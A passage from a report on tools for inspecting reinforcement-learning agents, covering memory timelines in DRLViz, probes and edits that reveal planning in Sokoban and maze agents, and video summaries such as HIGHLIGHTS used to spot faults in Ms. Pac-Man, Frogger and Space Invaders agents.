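*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) studies an agent in ViZDoom, a research environment based on the video game Doom. The agent moves through a walled area and receives only a first-person image covering 90 degrees. It must collect a green armour, a red armour, a health pack and a blue "soul-sphere", in that order, within 525 steps, and it dies if it picks up an item too early.

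Suppose the soul-sphere is straight ahead. If the agent already has the other three items, it should walk forward. If it doesn't, walking forward ends the episode. The right action depends on what happened earlier, which the image may not show. The agent's network deals with this by updating a memory at every step:

h_t = Ψ(h_{t−1}, f_t)

Here f_t is a summary of the current image, h_{t−1} is the memory from the previous step, and Ψ is the part of the network that combines them. The new memory h_t consists of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, and the network calculates the action probabilities from these numbers alone. The agent can therefore act differently on two identical images. A saliency map might show that the agent responds to the soul-sphere in one case and not in the other, but it can't show what in the memory causes the difference.

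### A memory drawn as a timeline

The main view in DRLViz is a heat map with one column for each step of the episode and one row for each of the 128 numbers. Negative values are blue, positive values are orange, and values near zero are grey. If a row turns orange when the agent picks up an item and stays orange afterwards, it may be a record of that event.

The rows have no names and no meaningful order, so DRLViz can sort them. One option puts the rows with the largest absolute values first. Another starts with the rows that change most from step to step. The user can apply either to the whole episode or to a selected interval.

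The other views are linked to the same moment. They include the first-person image with an optional saliency map, the probability of each action, and an overhead map of the agent's path. Selecting part of the path also selects the matching columns of the memory. Another chart shows each step as a dot and places steps with similar memories close together.

Below the memory heat map, DRLViz plots facts from the simulator, such as the agent's health and whether an item is in view. The user can drag these lines over the heat map to look for rows that change at the same time. One line shows how undecided the agent is, calculated as 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. With five actions the variance can't exceed 0.16, so even a completely certain agent scores 0.84, and it is more useful to compare scores with each other than with zero.

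### The same dead end twice

Jaunet and colleagues gave DRLViz to three researchers who build reinforcement learning agents, so this is one of the few evaluations whose participants resemble the designers this report is about. The first researcher had created the agent and its task, and had also helped design DRLViz.

This expert noticed on the chart of action probabilities that the agent had chosen "right" for almost 15 steps in a row. The replay showed the agent in a dead end, turning until it faced the way it had come. A second run of right turns appeared elsewhere in the episode, and the map showed that it happened in the same dead end. The expert concluded that the agent went back there while searching for items because its memory had not recorded the dead end.

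The explanation is plausible, and it would lead a designer to work on the agent's memory rather than its reward. But the evidence for it comes mostly from the map and the action chart. The memory might have contained the dead end without the rest of the network using it. A designer could check by training a probe on the memory to tell whether the agent has already visited that place. If the probe did well, the information would be there and the fault would lie in how the agent uses it.

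The third expert's work shows that a designer who looks at only one episode can easily mislabel a row. In one episode, a row was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, so the expert took it as a record of having seen the green armour. In another episode, however, the same row began grey. The first episode had started with the red armour in view, and the second with no armour in view. The expert then decided that the row recorded whether the agent had seen either armour, and also whether it had collected the green one.

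All three experts concluded that the agent had learned to look for one item at a time and that it stored which items it had collected, but not where it had seen the others. One sign of this was that when the soul-sphere came into view before the agent had collected the first three items, the saliency map didn't highlight it and the memory didn't visibly change. After the agent had collected those items, the map highlighted the sphere and the memory changed.

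### What the experts thought of the tool

Each expert watched a ten-minute demonstration, used DRLViz for 35 minutes and then answered questions. Two called it easy to use and interesting for explaining the agent's behaviour, while the third felt "overwhelmed at first". All three rated the chart of similar memories as the most useful view, and they used it to find the phases of an episode. They found the zoom hard to use because they lost sight of the rows they were following. Two had trouble understanding some sorting options.

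These are opinions from three people, one of whom had helped to build the tool. The study included no comparison with a plain video and no planted fault, so we can't tell how often the experts' explanations were right. Jaunet and colleagues say that DRLViz provides hints for hypotheses, which researchers must test outside the tool.

They did run one such test, on an agent with a memory of 512 numbers and the easier task of collecting health packs to stay alive. They kept the half of the memory with the largest values and set the rest to zero. Over 100 episodes, the agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about 38 health packs in both cases. A designer would therefore have learned very little about this agent's behaviour from at least half of the rows on its timeline.

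### Reading a plan square by square

With a timeline, the user sees a pattern and then has to guess what it means. With a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept and then checks whether the agent's internal state contains it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find out whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban.

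In this version of Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The agent receives the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need memory to know where things are, but it can use its memory to continue an unfinished calculation.

The agent's network suits this purpose. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and Bush and colleagues call each run a tick. After training on 250 million steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a separate model of the game in which to try out moves.

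Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that the agent would store two things for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which a box will next be pushed off the square

Each label can be up, down, left, right or never, and is determined by what the agent did later in the same episode. If the next box to leave a square was pushed left, that square's label is "left" until the push happens. The label then changes to the direction of the next push off that square, or to "never" if there isn't one.

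A separate probe for each layer and each concept takes the 32 numbers g for one square and calculates a score for every possible answer:

score_k = w_k · g

The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The probe has 32 weights for each of five answers, 160 in all, so it is much too simple to solve a Sokoban level itself. The researchers also trained larger probes, which receive the numbers for a 3-by-3 block of squares. They trained all the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in other levels.

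### Accuracy against the baselines

Most squares on a board are "never" squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (how many of the squares marked "up" are correct) with recall (how many of the true "up" squares the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated this for each of the five answers and took the average, so that "up" counts as much as "never". As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the board the agent receives instead of its memory. These averages follow from their scores for each answer:

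| What the probe receives | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| One square of the memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square of the memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square of the memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 by 3 squares of the memory, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because whether a box will ever cross an empty square depends on the rest of the board, which the baseline does not receive. For box pushes, it correctly classified 99.8% of the "never" squares but none of the squares from which a box would go up, down or left. A more informative result is that adding the neighbouring squares doubled the baseline's score but only slightly improved the probes on the memory. This suggests that the agent stores its prediction for a square at that same square.

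Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions. They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, on the whole memory of a layer to predict the agent's action up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than the same probes trained on the board. The agent apparently organises its plan by place rather than by time, so arrows on a board show it more faithfully than a list of upcoming moves.

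The researchers drew the predictions as arrows, teal for the agent's moves and purple for box pushes, and left the "never" squares empty. The arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Some were wrong or missing, more often for the agent's moves than for the boxes. Each arrow is only a prediction by the probe, and the display doesn't show whether a wrong or missing arrow comes from a mistake by the probe or a gap in the agent's plan.

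### How plans form and change

The network runs for three ticks before each move, so Bush and colleagues could draw the arrows after each tick and watch a plan develop while the agent stood still. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, but a box in the corridor would have blocked the agent from finishing the level. Over the next ticks, a longer route replaced the one through the corridor. In other levels, the arrows at first led two boxes to the same target, and then one route changed to a different target.

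A route often grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two ends met, and several routes could grow during the same tick. The agent also formed routes for the boxes on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, although it sometimes lost the plan after many steps. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in three of five published examples and stayed on the longer route in the other two.

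The researchers designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often each pattern occurs. For a broader test, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became a better prediction of what the agent later did.

In a further test, the agent started next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box straight onto the target blocked the corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent had to stand still for three steps to solve at least half. The arrows showed the route in the long corridors growing backwards from the far end, and the agent's plan for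 the first box changed only when this route reached the entrance, which suggests why the agent needed the extra time.

The agent fails in a long corridor because it starts on the first box before finishing its plan for the other one. Giving it more time before its first move solves the problem without changing the rewards. From above, however, the failure looks like greed for the first box's quick reward, so a designer might change the rewards instead.

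### Changing the plan to change the route

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent follows the plan that the probes read. A probe's weights w_k for an answer such as "left" point in the direction in which the memory has to move for the probe to give that answer. The researchers added these weights to the memory at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short path, and the weights for the right direction to the first square of the long one. In another 200 levels they did the same for a box that could reach its target by two routes. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer way. As a control, they repeated everything with random weights of a similar size. The table gives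 the success rates in per cent:

| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The control matters because random weights also sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases, so disturbing the memory along the short path is evidently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The results for random weights also varied widely between sets. The probe weights were much more successful, and in the examples the researchers drew, the arrows had also moved to the longer route.

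These changes made the agent do worse, but almost any damage to a network can do that, so it is more impressive that similar changes could make the agent do better. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 further levels that had a corridor to keep clear. When the researchers added the weights for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, it solved levels it had failed before. How often this worked depended on the layer and on how strongly they applied the weights.

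### Why an accurate probe is weaker evidence

An accurate probe shows that the agent's internal state contains the probed information, but the agent may not use it. Suppose a network computes the direction of the next push in one layer and copies it to a later layer, where nothing else uses the copy. A probe on the copy would be very accurate, but changing the copy would not affect the agent's actions.

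Bush and colleagues found a difference of this kind in another Sokoban agent, with nine layers and one tick per move. Probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but changing a box's route worked far better at layer 6. In a third agent, which has no memory, changing routes was very successful at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later ones. A designer who chose the layer with the most accurate probe could therefore watch a layer where the plan is easy to read but has less influence on behaviour.

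A probe can also compute some of the information itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the whole board from its internal state, but their first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board from the moves. Later researchers succeeded with simple linear probes, once they labelled each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

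Editing the internal state gave separate evidence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the researchers altered only the network's internal board, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The list of moves stayed the same, so only the edit could have caused the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

An intervention that is too strong takes the network into states that never occur in normal play. Bush and colleagues found that very weak and very strong interventions were both less successful than moderate ones. Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the probe has found everything the agent uses, or only what it uses.

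### A plan that is readable without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked more closely at another Sokoban agent with three layers and three ticks. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory by hand and could read many directly as maps. For example, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. They labelled 59 channels as parts of a route and found no clear meaning for 21.

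To check the labels, they erased what the route channels had stored from the previous step, which cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. They also tried to make the agent take a different next action, either by changing the route channels or by using probes:

| What they changed | Success for box moves | Success for agent moves |
|---|---|---|
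| Route channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight both to the route channels and to channels that merely vary with them. The difference is small for boxes but large for the agent's own moves. Even the route channels had limited success there, partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

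Their work also shows how the agent plans when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The agent stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it to the short-term channels after the first box has passed. Bush and colleagues defined their arrows by the next push, so their board can show only one of the two pushes. A designer who wants to see the whole plan would need a second layer of arrows.

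The channels also helped explain how the agent builds its routes. The network's weights copy a high number from one square to the next, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles add negative numbers that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The numbers do not record how long a route is, even though the agent loses a little reward with every step. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

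Using these findings, the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes. The agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, then solved a 40 by 40 level. They studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

### Arrows in a maze

The maze network from the previous section, which sometimes goes to the top right corner instead of the cheese, offers a different use of arrows. To see its policy across a whole maze, the researchers behind *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* placed the agent on every free square in turn and recorded its action probabilities. They drew an arrow on each square with these two components:

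horizontal = P(right) − P(left)
vertical = P(up) − P(down)

If the probability of "right" is 0.7 and that of "left" is 0.1, the horizontal part is 0.6 and the arrow clearly points right. If both are 0.45, they cancel out and the arrow almost vanishes. The arrow also almost vanishes if the agent is most likely to stand still, so the designer has to check the separate probabilities to tell the two cases apart.

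The maze arrows look like the Sokoban arrows but mean something different. A Sokoban arrow is a probe's estimate of what the agent will do later in its current situation. A maze arrow is the network's actual output for an agent standing on that square, so it doesn't depend on a probe that could be wrong, but it doesn't show why the agent would act that way.

To look for reasons, the researchers changed the network's internal state. They recorded the activations of one layer with and without the cheese in the maze, took the difference as a "cheese vector", and subtracted it while the network ran. They drew the arrows before and after the change, and a third picture showed only the arrows that had changed. In their example, the agent now mostly ignored the cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the square where the paths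 to the cheese and the corner separate.

Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the agent seek the cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A designer therefore can't assume that reversing a change will produce the opposite effect.

The edits mentioned in the previous section could redirect this agent by changing only one of the 32,768 activations in that layer. They worked less well when the target was far from the agent's usual route to the corner.

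To check whether the 11 cheese channels follow the cheese, the researchers replaced their contents with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so the label "cheese channel" is useful but incomplete.

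Some of the agent's habits were visible without looking inside it. In 82.4% of mazes, a simple formula based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the dividing square correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that the agent would reach it was right in 71.4% of mazes. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that the agent is drawn to cheese that is close in the image, even if it is behind a wall.

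### Probes in newer agents

The Sokoban and maze displays work well because the network's internal state has the same layout as the board. The Doom agent's 128 numbers have no such layout, so a designer would first need a probe that converts them into map locations. None of the Sokoban or maze studies tested whether the arrows help people understand an agent.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used the same kind of picture to compare agents. It trained probes on Sokoban agents with one, two, four or eight layers and drew the agents' planned moves over the first three steps of an episode. The four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than the two-layer agent. Such a comparison should also include a baseline, because these probes receive 3 by 3 squares, and Bush and colleagues' baseline already scored about 0.5 at that size.

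*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into a checklist for judging research by AI agents, which a designer could also use for other game-playing agents. It requires probes to do much better than a suitable baseline and to predict several steps ahead, not just the next action. Other items cover whether the plan improves from tick to tick and whether the agent revises a route that is blocked or worse than an alternative.

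Outside puzzle games, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to read a driving agent's plan and its predictions about nearby vehicles. A designer could draw both on an overhead view of the road. If the car braked for no visible reason, the designer could then check whether the agent had predicted that another vehicle would cut in.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies probes to language models that play games with hidden information, such as an opponent's strategy or private cards, and calls what the probes read "internal beliefs". The probes use the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt, just before it chooses an action, because any information that affects the choice has to be present there. The model may not use all of that information, so a designer who reads a correct "belief" about the opponent's cards still has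 to change it and see whether the model plays differently.

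## Video summaries of Frogger agents with built-in limitations

To use a saliency map, a set of reward bars or a decoded plan, a designer must first choose a moment to look at. An agent goes through thousands of moments, too many for a designer to watch. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) recorded 10,000 steps of play by each Ms. Pac-Man agent they studied in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, and showed people five clips of 21 steps, about 1% of the recording. What people learn from a behaviour summary like this depends on how a program picks the clips.

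### How HIGHLIGHTS picks moments

The easiest summary is the start of a game or a few random clips, but these mostly show routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, look instead for states where a wrong action would be costly, judged by the agent's own Q-values. The importance of a state s is the gap between its best and worst action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here is an invented example from Ms. Pac-Man:

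| Moment | Up | Down | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet junction | 310 | 300 | 305 | 302 | 10 |
| Ghost just to the left | 300 | 290 | 20 | 310 | 290 |
| Power pill just above | 520 | 290 | 350 | 340 | 230 |

If there is room for only two clips, the program leaves out the quiet junction. A large gap means the choice matters, but the agent may choose badly, so the designer still has to watch what it does.

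In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 games and kept the five states with the largest gaps, replacing the one with the smallest gap whenever it found a state with a larger one. Each became a clip of 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen state. A viewer would learn little from five clips of the same narrow escape, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and allows it to replace only that one.

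Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Amir and Amir showed 40 people summaries of two agents at a time and paid them a bonus for choosing the better player. With HIGHLIGHTS, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were misleading, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds by a further factor of 4.2 for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. It made no significant difference for the other pairs.

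People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they were significantly better at choosing between the 400-game and 2,000-game agents with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a summary has left out.

### Other reasons to show a moment

Choosing the better of two players is easier than working out what is wrong with one of them. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, wanted summaries that would also show where an agent needs improvement. Their program records what the agent does and selects moments for several different reasons, which they call interestingness elements:

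| Element | Moments it selects | What a designer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | States the agent visited most or least often | Typical behaviour, or gaps in experience |
| Certainty | States where the agent nearly always took the same action, or often varied it | What it has learned well, or where it needs more training |
| Peaks and dips | States with a value at least as high, or as low, as every state that followed | What it has come to prefer, or which situations are bad for it |
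| Sequence | The most likely path from a dip to a peak | How it gets out of difficulty |

For certainty, the program calculates how evenly the agent spread its actions in a state:

evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln N

Here p is the share of visits on which the agent took a given action, and N is the number of actions. For an agent with four actions, the evenness is 1 if it took each action equally often and 0.12 if it took one action 97% of the time and the others 1% each.

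The researchers included the training games in these statistics to capture situations that had been hard to learn. A state can therefore count as uncertain even if the trained agent now always does the same thing there. The clips came only from games played after training.

### Three agents that play Frogger

In Frogger, the player moves a frog across a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log, to reach lilypads at the top. The frog has three lives and 100 moves per level. The only input to Sequeira and Gervasio's agents is the type of thing in each of the four directions, such as a car, a log or water. The agents normally earn 5,000 points for reaching a lilypad and lose 200 for dying.

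The researchers trained three agents and built a limitation into two of them:

- The optimised agent detects cars up to 60 pixels to the side and 40 pixels above or below. One jump is 40 pixels.
- The high-vision agent detects cars at 140 and 120 pixels. This sounds like an advantage, but it makes the agent so cautious that it often runs out of moves.
- The fear-water agent has normal vision but loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what a lilypad is worth. Its Q-values also started at 0 instead of 5,000, which discouraged it from exploring.

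Rachum and colleagues call this study the closest precursor to their planned repair benchmark, because it used agents with known faults. The faults led to very different results over 2,000 test games:

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
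| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The fear-water agent can cross the road but then stops at the grass strip before the river, where a car usually hits it. A designer who looked only at a map of deaths would think that the agent had a problem with traffic and that the river was its safest area.

### What viewers believed about the agents

The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. They described the agents as "players" so that people would think they were watching humans. Each person saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, picked at random, with videos of all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each.

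Viewers marked the areas where each player spent most time and the areas where it needed more practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. To score the answers about practice, the researchers compared them with where each agent had died. In this table, 0 means that the two patterns match and 1 that they are as different as possible:

| Clips in the summary | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
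|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks in value | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Dips in value | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Peaks and dips | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Common situations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One sequence from a dip to a peak | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

No summary worked for every agent. Clips of dips alone made the optimised agent look worse than it was and made all three agents seem to fail about equally. Clips of rare situations worked perfectly for the optimised agent but very badly for the high-vision agent. The mix of common and rare situations was the most reliable on this question, but common situations alone better showed where the fear-water agent spent its time.

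The summary with one clip of each type led to many wrong beliefs and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people. Half of the clips in this summary also showed rare, uncertain or unfavourable moments, which made the agents look weaker. A single sequence of up to 80 steps gave people the most confidence and a fairly accurate idea of how the three agents ranked in ability.

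The results for the fear-water agent are harder to interpret. The researchers say viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, when its real difficulty was jumping onto logs. But they scored the answers by where the agent died, which is not always where its limitation lies. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so a viewer who correctly marked the river would have made the score worse. The score also ignored lives lost to the move limit, which were 70% of the high-vision agent's losses.

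The study did not test whether viewers could work out the cause, either. A designer who notices that a frog avoids the river still has to find out whether the fault is in its vision, its rewards or its training.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues tested whether adding a saliency map to each clip makes a summary more useful. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal points, one earned a reward only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

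They divided 133 people into four groups, who saw random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps in green. Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. They then chose the better player from each pair of agents, which a guess would get right half the time:

| What people saw | Correct choices of the better player | Score for naming objects |
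|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| Random clips and saliency maps | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps | 0.71 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips significantly affected the object scores, both with maps (p < 0.001) and without them (p = 0.008). It also improved the choice of player, but this improvement was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). The saliency maps had no significant effects, though there were two hints of a benefit. With random clips, people who had maps chose the better player somewhat more often (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who had maps described the strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents responded to the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

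Most participants didn't mention the saliency maps when they explained their answers. In pilot studies, some people took widely spread saliency as a sign of a good agent, although it meant that the agent had not yet learned what was important. The maps also depended too little on the network's last layers to clearly distinguish the reasons for one action from the reasons for another. Because of this study, Septon and colleagues later tried reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS clips instead.

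Designers might benefit more from the maps than these averages suggest. Among the 17 people who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw the clips alone. But each group had only four or five of these people.

### What the agent's own values leave out

HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own Q-values, so any errors in them also affect the summary. Suppose the agent in the first example had never learned that ghosts are dangerous, and gave "left" a value of 295 instead of 20. The gap would fall from 290 to 20, and the program would rank almost any moment near a power pill above this one. The agent would keep walking into ghosts, but the summary might not show it.

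Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may not recognise states that people consider important. This may be one reason their participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best agent. A designer needs a summary most when the agent is faulty, which is when its value estimates are least reliable.

Some errors would have the opposite effect. The fear-water agent gave jumping into the river a far lower value than any other action, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably choose moments at the riverbank, which is where a designer should look. Summaries tend to include dangers that the agent exaggerates and omit those it has missed.

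The Ms. Pac-Man agents that Huber and colleagues trained had nine actions, some of them nearly interchangeable, and two of the agents hardly used certain actions. The lowest Q-value could therefore be an arbitrary number that the agent had never had reason to correct, so the researchers used the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. This formula can understate the importance of a state in which the agent has two good actions. In the first example, it cuts the importance of the ghost from 290 to 10 because the agent has two good ways to escape.

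Unlike visit counts, peaks and dips also depend on the agent's values. This is a good reason to include common and rare situations in a summary of an agent that may be faulty. Amir and Amir also suggest combining the importance values of several agents. For example, a designer could use an older, healthy agent's Q-values to choose clips from a new agent's games.

Even a well-chosen summary can mislead people about how often something happens. Sequeira and Gervasio recommend adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short note on why each clip is there. A viewer who knows that a clip shows a rare failure is less likely to take it for normal behaviour.

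### Letting the designer ask for clips

A designer who suspects that an agent behaves in a certain way can search for clips of that behaviour. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds clips matching a description, without using the agent's values or looking inside its network. An expert first defines simple facts that a program can check in every frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user then chooses from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should change or stay the same in between.

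The system translates the choices into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, a user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "eventually" and G means "always from then on". The program converts the formula into a small machine that reads the recorded frames one by one until it finds a match. The menus for the driving simulation allow 30,000 queries, and those for Frogger allow more than 10 billion.

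The researchers noticed that their Frogger agent sometimes jumped back down for no apparent reason. A designer could ask for clips in which it does this while the way ahead is free. If there are many such clips, a nearby car in front does not explain the jumps, and the designer can change the query to test another idea.

Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, people without a technical background learned to understand and write queries. In the second, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in an agent with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. They used it to form hypotheses, check them and discard some. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier account of the work, adds that these participants were more open to new ideas and felt more in control. The benefit seems to come from repeated checking, so a designer who runs only one query may gain much less.

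The system can find only what someone has defined. If the menus have no option for distance to the riverbank, a designer can't ask about it. An empty result shows that the behaviour is missing from the recordings, but the agent might still do it.

*Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that draws an episode as a route on a map, without using queries or Q-values. The program compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, groups frames that are close in content and time, and draws one typical image per group, with lines connecting the images in order. In a pilot study, nine people from computer science without expertise in reinforcement learning had to match an animation to one of six agents' routes. Their accuracy was not significantly different from when they used full animations, but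 nine people are too few to show that the two methods work equally well.

### Images of moments that never happened

Recorded clips can't show what would have made the agent act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) generate altered game screens to show this. One network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and its training discourages it from keeping information about the agent's action. A second network rebuilds the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the picture.

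To find suitable probabilities, the program starts from a compressed version z₀ of the agent's internal state and searches for a nearby state z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

The first term keeps the change small. The second term decreases as the probability π of the alternative action a′ rises. The designer sees the original screen, the altered one and a picture that highlights the differences.

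The researchers tested this on Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship and shoots at rows of aliens. They trained one normal agent and one that couldn't see its own ship. Finding a suitable fault was difficult. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, which made the fault obvious, while hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were. The agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost as well as the normal one, and people could not reliably identify it by watching.

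Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched one game by each agent and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied ten explained screens per agent, noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to, saw a chart of their own answers and decided again. Half of them saw generated screens. The other half saw the most similar real screen, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently:

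| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Similar real screens | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

With the generated screens, 60% also correctly named the ship as the object the agent couldn't see, up from none. The ship never moved in the faulty agent's altered screens. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, which made the important difference hard to find, and some showed the ship in a new place. Both groups followed the same procedure, so a second chance to answer can't explain the improvement.

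The task was still much easier than a designer's. Participants knew that one of two agents was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four objects. The researchers knew which agent was faulty and adjusted the image generator for that agent to make the changes more visible. A designer who suspects a fault in a single agent would not know what to adjust.

Some of the generated screens also show situations that cannot occur in the game. In a separate test, 30 people rated their realism at 4.00 out of 6, compared with 4.97 for real screens. One Seaquest screen showed two submarines, although the player has only one. A designer should therefore treat these screens as suggestions and, where the game allows it, set up the same situations to see what the agent does.

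## Linked views for developers and reward designers

In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) asked experienced developers how they check the agents they train. The developers mostly watched videos and tracked metrics such as total reward. None regularly used explanation methods such as saliency maps, and some doubted that the maps were valid.

A reward chart shows when something changed and a video shows what the agent did, but the developer has to match the two by hand. Linked views do this automatically. When the user selects a point on one chart, the other charts and the view of the environment jump to the same moment. DRLViz does this for an agent's memory. Several research groups have built such interfaces, and one has tested a score and a plot for people who choose rewards.

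### Vizarel and the store of past experience

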